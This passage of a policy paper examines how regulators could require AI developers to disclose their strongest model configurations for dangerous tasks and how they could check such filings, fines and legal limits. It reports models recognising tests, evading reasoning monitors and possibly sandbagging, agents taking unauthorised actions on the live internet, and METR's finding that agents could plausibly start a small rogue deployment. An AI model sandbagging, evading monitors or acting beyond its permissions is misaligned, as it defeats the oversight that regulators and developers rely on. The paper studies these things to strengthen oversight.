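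The paper summarises and builds on four others. Kwon and Casper, in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call for regular reports on internal models as well as incident reports. Stix and colleagues, in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, combine regular reports with outside evaluation or an oversight body. Chan and colleagues (2026) propose measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, such as shifts of staff and computing power towards internal use. Delaney and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a rule for when to update a report. Regular reports and outside evaluations would reveal a configuration only if they described the set-up behind each score, and Chan and colleagues' measures would reveal neither configurations nor scores.

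An older proposal, from McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) in *AI Model Registries*, is a national register where developers would enter each frontier model before releasing it. An entry would include the model's size, architecture and training data, the computing power used in training, and "the mechanism and results" of any evaluations. That wording could require a lot, since the mechanism might well include the scaffold and the budget. To save effort, a developer could keep entries up to date only for its most capable models in each measurable dimension. This is close to reporting the strongest configuration for each task, but the register compares models rather than configurations, so the best set-up of an older model could drop out. The register also wouldn't cover Heron's newer checkpoint, which the company hasn't released.

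Other proposals focus on the use of AI to build AI. In October, ARI proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Under ARI's earlier August blueprint, developers would report the share of computing power that goes to autonomous research work and the share of that work's output that a person examines. Developers could add their own estimates, such as the hours of human work the AI replaced, but only as a supplement, because auditors can't check estimates as easily.

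Anthropic has volunteered some numbers of this kind. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that in September 2026 the company said Claude led 26% of its research and development, up from almost nothing in February, with about 30,000 agents at work at any time. An official could learn from this that Anthropic's internal set-up had become much more productive, but not which checkpoint or scaffold was responsible. Such figures would still help officials judge when to ask for more information.

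The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would authorize federal evaluators to request developers' internal measurements of AI-driven development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Another House bill would have the Federal Trade Commission write transparency rules for large models. The items listed in FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* mostly concern how a company trained a model, including its data and computing power.

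| Proposal | Describes the configuration? | Gives scores? | When due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | In part | Yes, on a few benchmarks | Every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change |
| McKernon and colleagues | In part, through the "mechanism" of evaluations | Yes | Before release, then a check twice a year |
| ARI's August research filings | No | No, only shares of computing power and human review | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change |
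| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Only if officials' requests extend that far | Measurements of AI-driven development | On request |
| House transparency bill | Mostly training details | Some documentation of tests | Before release, with later updates |

None of them clearly asks for a developer's best result together with the set-up that achieved it.

### A specimen filing

The page below is an invented example of what such a filing might contain. No law or published proposal prescribes its layout or figures.

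| Field | Specimen entry for Heron |
|---|---|
| Task | Break into a simulated company network and copy a marked file, on 100 networks not used in earlier tests |
| Version | Released version, retrained not to refuse |
| Scaffold | Internal research scaffold: one copy plans, up to eight carry out the plan, all share notes |
| Tools | Terminal, network scanner and code editor; no internet access and no human help |
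| Budget | Up to $1,000 per network, counting every copy of the model; average spent, $240 |
| Attempts | Four per network, at up to $250 each; one success is enough, and the target server confirms it |
| Safeguards | Refusal training undone, filters off, monitoring on. With the paid agent's safeguards restored, the same set-up succeeded on 2 networks |
| Result | 42 of 100 networks (95% confidence interval: 33% to 52%). Single attempts succeeded 24% of the time |
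| Search effort | Three engineers for four weeks. They tried 38 configurations on 100 other networks, for about $0.9 million; this one came first, with 49 |
| Known stronger variants | Two trial runs at about $3,000 each broke into networks that defeated this configuration. A newer checkpoint is better at repairing software, but nobody has tried it on this task |

An official could see from this page that luck probably helped the configuration win the search, since its result fell from 49 networks to 42, so 42 is the better figure to use. If the four attempts were independent, a 24% success rate on each would produce at least one success 67% of the time. The actual figure is 42%, so the attempts tend to fail on the same networks, and running more attempts would help less than if they were independent.

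The row on search effort indicates how far to trust 42% as a limit on what Heron can do, although the last row shows that Heron can do more with a larger budget.

The last row is also the easiest to abuse, because an engineer can always imagine a stronger variant and a developer can claim to have thought of none. The law could limit the row to two things that leave records: any better result obtained outside the stated budget, however informal the test, and any version or scaffold that staff already use for other work but haven't tried on the named task.

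With five tasks and three budgets, a developer would send fifteen such pages, many nearly identical. Most of the expense would be in the testing. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost of their own reports, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. The same would probably be true here, since a company can't find its best recorded result until it has collected its records.

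### What should make a new filing due?

Fixed dates are the simplest trigger, and the American states already use quarterly dates for their summaries of internal risk. Charnock and colleagues think fixed dates are easier to enforce, while filings after a significant change give the regulator more information but depend on the developer to notice the change. They would require a report after 90 days or after a significant change in how the developer uses its internal models, whichever comes first. They concede that such changes may be frequent, which could tempt developers to rush their reports or file them improperly, and they leave the definition of "significant" to later work.

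Delaney and colleagues suggest that a developer update the report when something invalidates its safety case, the structured argument that its use of a model is safe enough. The depth of the report would depend on how much the capability or risk had grown, so a quarter with little change might need only a short confirmation. But a developer that still believes its safety case would not have to send an update, as with the EU's Model Report. Charnock and colleagues partly address this by asking for a report on any new privileged use of a model, even if the safety case still holds.

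ARI bases its timing on that of listed American companies, which file reports for investors every quarter and within four business days of certain important events. In the August blueprint, the event that would trigger a report is a material shift in the automation of AI research.

A duty to disclose the strongest known configuration could have a simpler trigger, similar to the one for pesticide studies. The developer would file when a configuration beat its last filed result on a named task and budget by a set margin, or completed a task that no earlier configuration had completed. If each score comes from 100 separate tasks, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance alone would produce a 15-point gain less than 2% of the time in any one comparison. The margin should be measured from the last filed result because otherwise a developer could improve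 by 10 points every month and never have to file.

Three events at Heron's developer show how these triggers differ.

| Trigger | New scaffold | Tenfold larger budget | Outsider's better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Up to 90 days later | Up to 90 days later | Up to 90 days later, if the form asks about outsiders |
| Significant change in internal use | If staff adopt it widely | If staff use it widely | No |
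| Safety case no longer holds | If the case relied on the old score | If the case relied on the old limit | If the case relied on outsiders doing worse |
| Material shift in research automation | If it automates much more research | If it automates much more research | No |
| New best result on a named task | Once someone runs the task | If the regulator named a large enough budget | Once the developer repeats it |

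Suppose first that engineers build a new scaffold to debug the company's own code. The scaffold would also raise Heron's hacking score from 42% to 60%, but nobody has checked. If it automates enough research, the developer could have to file within days under ARI's trigger, but the filing would cover research, not hacking. Under the best-result trigger, the developer would file nothing until someone ran the hacking task. To close that gap, the law could require a developer to rerun the named tasks in any scaffold that uses more than, say, 5% of the developer's internal computing. A small extension of Charnock and colleagues' question about computing shares would supply that figure.

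Next, the company raises the limit from $1,000 to $10,000 per network. In the illustration AISI gave for its hacking tests, each doubling of the budget added a little over five points, so a tenfold increase would add about 18. Heron would again reach about 60%, with no new engineering. But its best result within $1,000 wouldn't have changed, and a regulator that had named no larger budget would learn of the improvement only through the row on stronger variants. If the regulator had also named a budget of $100,000, the new result would count there. Scores at several budgets would also let officials estimate the scores at budgets in between, so they wouldn't need a new page every time a customer paid for a longer run.

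If computing prices fell by 90%, the $10,000 run would cost $1,000, and the developer would have to file even though Heron hadn't changed. The developer should have to file in that case, because a criminal with $1,000 could then do more. But this requires the developer to recalculate old results at current prices before each regular filing.

In the third event, an outside researcher publishes a scaffold in which the paid agent breaks into 70 of the 100 networks. Nothing has changed inside the company, so two of the five triggers aren't met. Even the best-result trigger depends on the developer repeating the test, so the law would need to require a rerun. CORE-Bench's organisers took three days to check an outsider's result, so 30 days should be ample. If the researcher published the score but kept the scaffold private, the developer could at least report the claim as unconfirmed.

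A single deadline would suit none of these events well, because four business days is too short to retest a score that may have been luck, and 30 days is too long to wait before reporting that a model can now attack a power grid. The developer could send a brief notice of the task and the score within four business days of first recording the score, then the full page, with a retest on fresh tasks, within 30 days. Counting from the first record would stop a company from delaying the notice by postponing the retest.

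The regular filing would still be useful when nothing had beaten the old record, as long as the developer updated the row on search effort. A report of "no change" is reassuring only if the developer has spent, say, a month looking for a better configuration.

### Who should receive it?

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. Such wide sharing works for a warning about a common flaw, but the full specimen page should go only to the regulator or a tester working for it. A competitor could use the page to build a better agent, and a thief could use it to decide which checkpoint to steal.

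The proposals mostly agree on keeping details private. McKernon and colleagues want governments to run the register themselves, with little outsourcing. ARI would keep research filings confidential and require public summaries only for the category on safety, evaluation and oversight, which is less commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues add that publishing even the share of computing power a company devotes to internal work could be harmful, since rivals might respond by speeding up their own automated research.

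For the public account, they prefer a separate report on a regular schedule. A section in the safety document for each new model would be convenient, but it would miss internal work unrelated to that release. For configurations, the public report could be very short. Heron's developer might state only that it knows of a set-up substantially better at hacking than anything it sells, and that the regulator has the details.

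## How could a regulator check that nothing stronger was left out?

Regulators can show that a filing is wrong much more easily than they can show it is complete. Suppose Heron's developer files a success rate of 42%, and an official finds an earlier test in the company's records that reached 60% on the same task and budget. Unless the 60% was luck, the filing was wrong. But if officials search for a month and find nothing better, they may have looked in the wrong place, a problem weapons inspectors also had in Syria.

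To show that a developer knowingly left out a stronger configuration, a regulator has to find the better result in the developer's own records. If an outsider scores 60%, higher than the developer disclosed, a stronger configuration exists, but the developer may not have known about it. A single run can disprove a claim that no configuration has ever completed a task, but it can't disprove a reported average score.

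### Three claims to check

A developer that files its strongest known configuration claims that the configuration exists as described, that it scores what the developer reports, and that the developer knows of nothing stronger. Officials can check the first two claims by inspecting and running the model. The third is about what people at the company know, so officials also need records and interviews to check it.

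| Method | Does the configuration exist as described? | Is the score right? | Does the developer know of anything stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the filed set-up | Yes, if officials can inspect the version and scaffold | Yes, within the limits of chance | No help |
| Search independently for a better set-up | No help | No help | Shows only whether something stronger exists |
| Sample the test logs | Shows what the developer ran | Shows how it counted successes | Yes, if the log is complete |
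| Compare computing records | Shows roughly how much computing power it used | No help | Can reveal tests missing from the log |
| Interview staff | Can expose errors | Can expose errors | Yes, if staff are candid |
| Watch what users achieve | No help | No help | Gives officials a reason to look again |

### Rerunning the filed set-up

Officials first need to know that they are testing the right version. A model's name is not enough to identify it, since the early and released versions of Mythos 5.2 differed. The developer could include in each filing a cryptographic hash of the weights and of the scaffold's code. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash.

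At the average cost in Heron's specimen filing, repeating the test on 100 new networks would cost about $24,000. Two such scores can differ by several points by chance, so officials could confidently dispute the filed 42% only if their own score differed from it by about 14 points or more. One rerun would expose the error about four times in five if the set-up's true success rate were 60%, but only about one time in eight if it were 50%.

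A rerun also can't detect the simplest way to cheat, which is to file an accurate description of the second-best configuration.

### Searching for a better set-up

A regulator could give its own engineers, or an outside team, the same model and budget and ask them to beat the score the developer reported. If they succeed easily, the developer either searched badly or left something out. If they fail, the regulator can be somewhat more confident in the filing.

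How much a failed search should reassure a regulator depends on how good the search team is. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a clearly stronger configuration exists within the budget, and that a good team would find it half the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance falls to about 18%. If a second team also finds nothing, the chance falls further, but by a smaller amount if both teams tried the same published scaffolds.

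*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why such a search is more convincing when the danger is a criminal misusing the model than when it is the model acting on its own. A regulator can give its testers advantages that the criminal lacks, such as a version without refusal training and permission to fine-tune it. If skilled testers still fail, an outsider with only the monitored public product will probably fail too. For the second danger, testers have to come close to the limit of what the model can do, and nobody knows how to show that they have.

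Barnett and Thiergart propose requiring developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that they have drawn out the model's full abilities. Outside experts would review the list. Heron's developer might have to explain why it stopped after 38 configurations, and an expert could reply that the developer had never tried the most promising configuration. The proposal goes well beyond disclosure, because regulators could halt development if the developer couldn't justify its assumptions.

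### Sampling the test logs

Reading every test log would take too long, but a regulator can find an omission that shows up often in the logs by reading a fairly small random sample. If 2% of the logged runs show something stronger than the filed configuration, a random sample of 150 runs has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98^150).

If something appears in a fraction *p* of runs, officials need to sample about 3/*p* runs for a 95% chance of finding it. That means 300 runs for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. A reviewer who recognises a stronger run only half the time would need twice as many.

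A random sample will probably miss the best results if they are rare. With 38 configurations, 100 networks and up to four attempts each, the log of Heron's search might contain 15,000 attempts. A random sample of 150 would have only about a 2% chance of including either of the two $3,000 trial runs that outdid the filed configuration. If officials sorted the log by cost and read the 50 most expensive runs, they would find both. They should combine a random sample with the runs that cost the most, lasted the longest or scored the highest.

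Developers already check samples of their own logs. For example, Anthropic drew 1,000 random transcripts from its tests for dangerous capabilities and used a model to check them for refusals and sandbagging, according to its account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. If a problem affects 0.3% of transcripts, a sample that large has a 95% chance of including at least one example, although the model doing the checking might not recognise it.

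These calculations all assume that the log is complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a company can miss records even when it is trying to find them all. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

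The fourth incident was not in the original 141,000 transcripts, so no sample of them could have included it. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no further incidents as serious as the first four.

This suggests that a regulator should ask for a list of every system that stores test results before deciding which ones to sample, because the developer's idea of what is relevant may be too narrow. The regulator will also need AI to read logs on this scale, and should have people, or a model from another company, recheck some of the AI's findings. A better way of running Heron may be harder to find than internet access, which leaves web addresses to search for, because the most distinctive trace may be a high score in an engineer's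 private notes.

### Computing records, interviews and later use

Computing records offer a separate check on whether the log is complete. If the company's accounts showed that Heron's search team had used $3 million of computing power that month, not the $0.9 million in the filing, officials could ask what the other $2.1 million had paid for. The explanation might be innocent, such as failed runs or work on another model. This check would miss small tests, since two $3,000 runs are 0.2% of $3 million.

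METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that outsiders can use such records. METR examined internal figures on training compute to find out why Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in that compute wasn't the reason. A regulator looking for unreported tests would need equally detailed figures on the compute used to run models.

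The Indian Express reports that, in interviews and informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with a company progressing only twice as fast, and METR found the answers difficult to interpret. Interviews are therefore a poor way to measure a model, but they could be very useful for deciding which configurations to check. An official could ask several engineers separately which set-up they use for their hardest problems, then check whether anyone had tried it on the filed task. Employees will speak more freely if the law protects them from retaliation.

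After release, a regulator can also watch what users achieve. If someone beats Heron's filed score within a week, using a published scaffold and the same budget, officials have a good reason to search the developer's logs for that scaffold. Independent road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating in much the same way. But this evidence comes late, and the first public sign of a hacking ability might be a crime committed with it. Watching users also can't help with Heron's research agent, because it has no outside users.

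### How much access do testers need?

In January 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues) proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators. It matches the levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice, which requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about the set-up and tests | Time |
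|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("best practice") | Send it requests and read its answers and written reasoning; use checkpoints and a helpful-only version; switch filters on or off | The system prompt, the tools and permissions, and brief statements about internal results | At least 20 business days |
| 2 ("state of the art") | Also fine-tune it on their own data, change how it selects words and see the probabilities behind its choices | Also the settings used when it runs, how its tools connect and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days |
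| 3 ("more innovative") | Also examine and change its internal calculations, and fine-tune it in more flexible ways | Also how the scaffold works, plus full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The third column matters more than the second for checking a configuration. A tester at level 1 could run Heron without its safeguards but might not learn enough about the research scaffold to rebuild it. The scaffold's design and the full test transcripts are available only at level 3. Charnock and colleagues don't require a company to choose the same level for everything, so a regulator could combine level 2 access to the model with level 3 information, and examine the model's internal calculations only if it suspected sandbagging.

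Access had often been much more limited than this. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually don't have time to build a scaffold suited to the model or rerun failed tests. In another case, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. A regulator couldn't use an assurance like that to check a filing, because it would come from the company that made the filing.

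The paper's classification relies on public accounts of access, so it may miss companies that privately allowed more. It found no company that had given outside evaluators level 3 access to the inside of a closed model, but it describes level 2 as clearly achievable. Giving evaluators more time also has a drawback, because a model can change considerably during a 20-day test before release, and the results may describe a version that nobody ends up using.

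### What METR could and couldn't establish

METR has come closer than any other outside group to checking the internal models of several companies at once. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the models were improving. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company before publishing a joint one.

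METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the joint report, so METR had more independence than in some earlier work. But they could remove private information about themselves, and METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to its assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with companies. It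 concluded that the pilot did not provide robust accountability.

The assessment also doesn't show whether each company handed over its strongest configuration. METR wasn't trying to answer that question, and a company's most capable model can be run without its most capable scaffold. A regulator could copy much of METR's method, but it would need to prevent companies from withdrawing silently and to choose for itself which models and scaffolds to inspect.

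METR's next review relied on much less evidence. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's report but had no other new access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but asked only for minor changes.

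The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They did not think the company's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Access to the full document therefore changed their view of the safeguards, but it didn't let them check whether the document was complete.

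METR had much deeper access for its eleven-week study of AI research at Anthropic, and its understanding of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that progress had mostly not sped up, an argument that the internal models' scores made untenable.

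Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. Confidential filings to a regulator would create the same problem, because even if officials saw everything and reached a sound conclusion, outsiders could not check it. A second public body with full access, such as a national auditor, could reduce the need to trust the regulator.

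### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell when someone is testing them, and some may do worse on purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says its own assessment is limited because models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and may be better at acting covertly.

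Neither finding shows that these models hid dangerous abilities, but both make low scores harder to trust. If Heron could break into 60% of networks but held back whenever it noticed a test, the developer might honestly report 42%. Repeating the test 10,000 times would narrow the confidence interval around 42% without correcting the error. The interval on the specimen page accounts only for chance variation, not for a model that consistently underperforms.

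Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, makes it harder to show that a filing is complete, so a filing can be wrong even if everyone at the company is honest. It doesn't weaken the evidence when someone finds a better result. High scores are still convincing if officials rule out cheating and errors in the test, because a model can't break into a network without the ability to do so.

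Records of a model's ordinary work may help. If the model does much better at that work than in a similar test, officials should ask why. But this comparison isn't possible for tasks that nobody does in ordinary work, such as designing a weapon.

Even without sandbagging, scores on the named tasks for AI research may become a weaker check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

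### Staff, computing power and security

A regulator that wanted to repeat every developer's search would need a large team. Matching the effort in Heron's specimen filing for five tasks at ten developers would take $45 million and 600 engineer-weeks, or about 13 engineers working full time for a year. That is about a third of the European AI Office's safety staff before enforcement began, and those staff have many other duties.

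Large budgets make even a simple rerun expensive. At up to $100,000 per network, rerunning a test on 100 networks could cost $10 million. Using ten networks would cost at most $1 million, but the score would have a standard error of about 16 points.

Regulators could save money by thoroughly checking a few pages chosen at random from each filing. If a developer files 15 pages each quarter and regulators check three, they have a 20% chance of picking a given false page. If the developer repeats the falsehood every quarter for a year, the chance of checking it at least once rises to 59%. Regulators could also pick more often from the pages where an error would be most dangerous.

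A law could also make developers pay for the computing power, as companies sometimes do now. METR accepts free access and tokens from several developers, and also provides technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with AISI. Few organisations have comparable experience, so a regulator would probably hire some of the people the companies already work with. Officials should at least decide for themselves how much computing power a test needs, because a developer that controlled the amount could make every rerun too short.

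Tests without safeguards can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident at AISI, one of the most experienced government testers, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI was running the model without its cyber safeguards and had deliberately given it internet access. In four other incidents, which Anthropic found in its own transcripts, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had left it connected. A regulator would need isolated networks, people watching and a reliable way to stop a test.

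The regulator would also hold information that thieves and rival companies want. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work with several developers could accidentally pass knowledge from one to another. Testers who can fine-tune a model and study its filters may also learn how to get around them. The paper suggests keeping the weights on the developer's own servers, giving testers accounts that expire automatically, recording which files they open, and letting them read the most sensitive documents only on site.

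These precautions can make the testing less independent. If Heron runs on its developer's servers and the developer records everything the testers do, the developer can learn which tasks they chose and prepare for the next visit. A regulator could require the developer to turn off this logging, as the European Commission can, but the regulator would then have to keep its own record of what the testers did and protect it at least as well as the developer would.

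## What would make developers comply, and what legal limits apply?

A developer has little financial reason to file honestly if the maximum fine is $1 million and an honest filing could delay a product worth billions. Larger fines, sales bans and personal liability would change that, but they could also discourage developers from looking for strong configurations. In the United States, a law requiring developers to file facts confidentially would probably survive a constitutional challenge. Companies would have better grounds to challenge a law that made them publish their methods or opinions.

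### When concealment pays

The standard economic model of deterrence, which dates from work by the economist Gary Becker in 1968, compares the gain from breaking a rule with the expected penalty. Concealment pays when:

*G* > *p* × *F*

Here *G* is what the developer gains by hiding a result, *p* is the chance that a regulator detects and proves it, and *F* is the fine. The table shows this for a developer earning $50 billion a year, with a 10% chance of detection.

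| Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Time needed to earn it | Largest gain it would deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | 0.002% | 10 minutes | $100,000 |
| $3 million (New York and Illinois, later violations) | 0.006% | 32 minutes | $300,000 |
| 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion (EU) | 3% | 11 days | $150 million |

Suppose that reporting the research agent's hacking score would delay Heron's next release and cost the company $100 million. If the penalty were a single $1 million fine, Heron would save money by concealing the score, even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would deter Heron if the chance of detection were above about 7%.

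If courts counted each false page as a separate violation, fifteen false pages a quarter would expose the company to state fines of $60 million a year in California and up to $178 million in New York. But no state law requires such pages, so nobody knows how a court would count them.

Actual fines can also be far below the maximum, as DuPont's was. A developer might expect a low EU fine for political reasons too. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law.

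A regulator can also raise *p*. By July the Commission had asked for 38 more staff for the EU's AI Office. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the office should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. The formula supports this advice, because those developers probably gain the most from concealment.

Old omissions may escape punishment. The European Commission has five years to impose a fine under its procedural rules. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. If the conduct is continuing, the period starts only when it ends. The rules don't specify whether leaving a false filing uncorrected counts as continuing conduct, which could determine whether the Commission can still fine a developer after a delay as long as DuPont's.

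### Ordering a developer to fix or withdraw a model

A sales ban could cost a developer more than a fine. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a one-time penalty. If Heron earned $5 billion a year in the EU, a ban would cost it about $14 million a day in revenue, and the total loss would exceed the $1.5 billion fine after about 110 days.

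The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation. It can also reopen a closed case if its decision relied on incomplete or misleading information, so a developer that hides a result can't be sure its case will stay closed.

However, a sales ban has no direct effect on a model the developer never sells, such as Heron's newer checkpoint. A ban also hurts customers who depend on the product, so officials may be reluctant to impose one. A narrower order could restrict only the configuration the developer did not disclose, for example by capping Heron's token budget until the company filed a corrected page.

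### Making individuals responsible

Executives and engineers may fear prison or losing their jobs more than a fine on their employer. Under federal law, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can face up to five years in prison. That law wouldn't normally cover a filing made only to a state.

A disclosure law could also require a named executive to certify each filing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' financial reports, and willfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. An executive who faced similar penalties would probably ask every team leader at Heron's developer to confirm in writing that they knew of no better result. Because some executives might prefer not to be told, the certificate should state whom the company asked, which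 records it searched and what it found.

Whistleblowers could raise the chance of detection more cheaply than inspections. The EU's AI Office has a secure inbox where people who work with a developer can report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Anonymity may not protect an engineer if only three people knew about the result, and EU rules against retaliation may not help someone employed in California.

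California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who built Heron's research scaffold might not qualify, although other California laws protect employees more broadly. A disclosure law should cover anyone who might know about a stronger configuration, including contractors.

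The law could also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. At 10%, a whistleblower would receive $150 million from a $1.5 billion fine but only $100,000 from California's maximum fine, which would hardly make up for a lost career in AI.

### Leniency for prompt correction

A company that discovers an old omission can admit it or hope that nobody notices. In the simple model, it will admit the omission only if the reduced fine is less than *p* × *F*, the chance of detection times the full fine. If the chance of detection is 10%, the regulator would have to waive more than 90% of the fine to get the company to come forward. But if the regulator waived the whole fine for everyone, a developer could hide a result until after a product launch and then confess without paying a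 fine.

The EPA's standing audit policy, separate from its 1991 amnesty, deals with this by attaching conditions. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it, normally within 60, can avoid the punitive part of the penalty. The EPA can still recover any money the company gained from the violation. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm.

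An AI regulator could offer similar terms with a shorter deadline, as long as it didn't treat ordinary updates as confessions.

### The incentive not to look

If a company has to report only what it knows, it has a reason not to find out more, and heavier fines can strengthen that reason. Suppose a search for Heron's strongest hacking configuration would cost the company $0.9 million and produce knowledge worth $5 million. Suppose also that the search has a 30% chance of finding something that would cost $50 million to disclose, because of delays and extra safeguards.

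If the fine for concealment is $1 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the company will search and hide anything it finds, because its expected cost is only about $0.93 million. If the fine rises to $1.5 billion, hiding a result no longer pays. But the expected cost of searching and reporting honestly is $15.9 million, so the company won't search at all. The regulator learns nothing in either case, and with the higher fine the company also knows less about its own model.

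This problem is worst for dangerous tasks with little commercial value, such as weapons work.

A developer might also send sensitive tests through its lawyers to keep the results out of a filing. American legal privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts, so this tactic might fail.

Courts also sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court required proof that a company believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who cancelled a test because early runs looked alarming might meet that standard, but one who never planned the test probably wouldn't.

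Lawmakers could reduce the incentive in several ways, each with its own cost.

| Remedy | Why a developer would look harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Require a search of a fixed size | Not looking becomes a violation | The required size goes out of date, and a company can spend the money badly |
| Require a "reasonable" search | The standard rises as testing improves | Companies and regulators argue afterwards about what was reasonable |
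| Count what a prudent developer would have known | Ignorance is no longer a complete defence | Judgments made in hindsight may be unfair, and worried companies may over-report |
| Assume the worst about untested tasks | A good test is the only way to avoid restrictions | Harmless models face restrictions until someone tests them |
| Don't punish honest bad results | Finding a dangerous ability costs less | A company might present an old, hidden result as a new discovery |
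| Pay outsiders who beat a filed score | Someone else will look if the developer doesn't | The payments encourage people to build dangerous set-ups, and outsiders can't test internal models |

A good combination would be a fixed minimum search, a duty to search further when early results suggest that more effort would help, and protection from penalties for honest results. The regulator should still be able to ask for extra safeguards, because the filing would be much less useful otherwise. Some bad results will therefore still cost developers money, so the search has to be compulsory.

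Searching five tasks every quarter would cost Heron $18 million a year, based on the cost in its specimen filing. The company could afford that, since it is 0.036% of its revenue, but it is far more than a single $1 million fine. If a state required developers to search without raising its penalties, breaking the law would be cheaper than following it.

### Can the government make a company report?

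The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts judge mandatory disclosures by different standards, depending partly on what a company has to disclose. Few laws survive "strict scrutiny". Under "intermediate scrutiny", which courts often use for commercial speech, the government must show that a law serves a substantial interest without going much further than it needs to. The most lenient test requires little more than that the law be reasonable.

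A dispute over drug prices provides some of the most useful guidance. Oregon makes manufacturers explain certain price increases to a state department, which posts most of the information online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their disclosure. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the reporting requirement under intermediate scrutiny. The majority saw good reasons to treat reports to an agency more leniently than statements a company must make directly to the public, but it didn't decide whether courts should do so.

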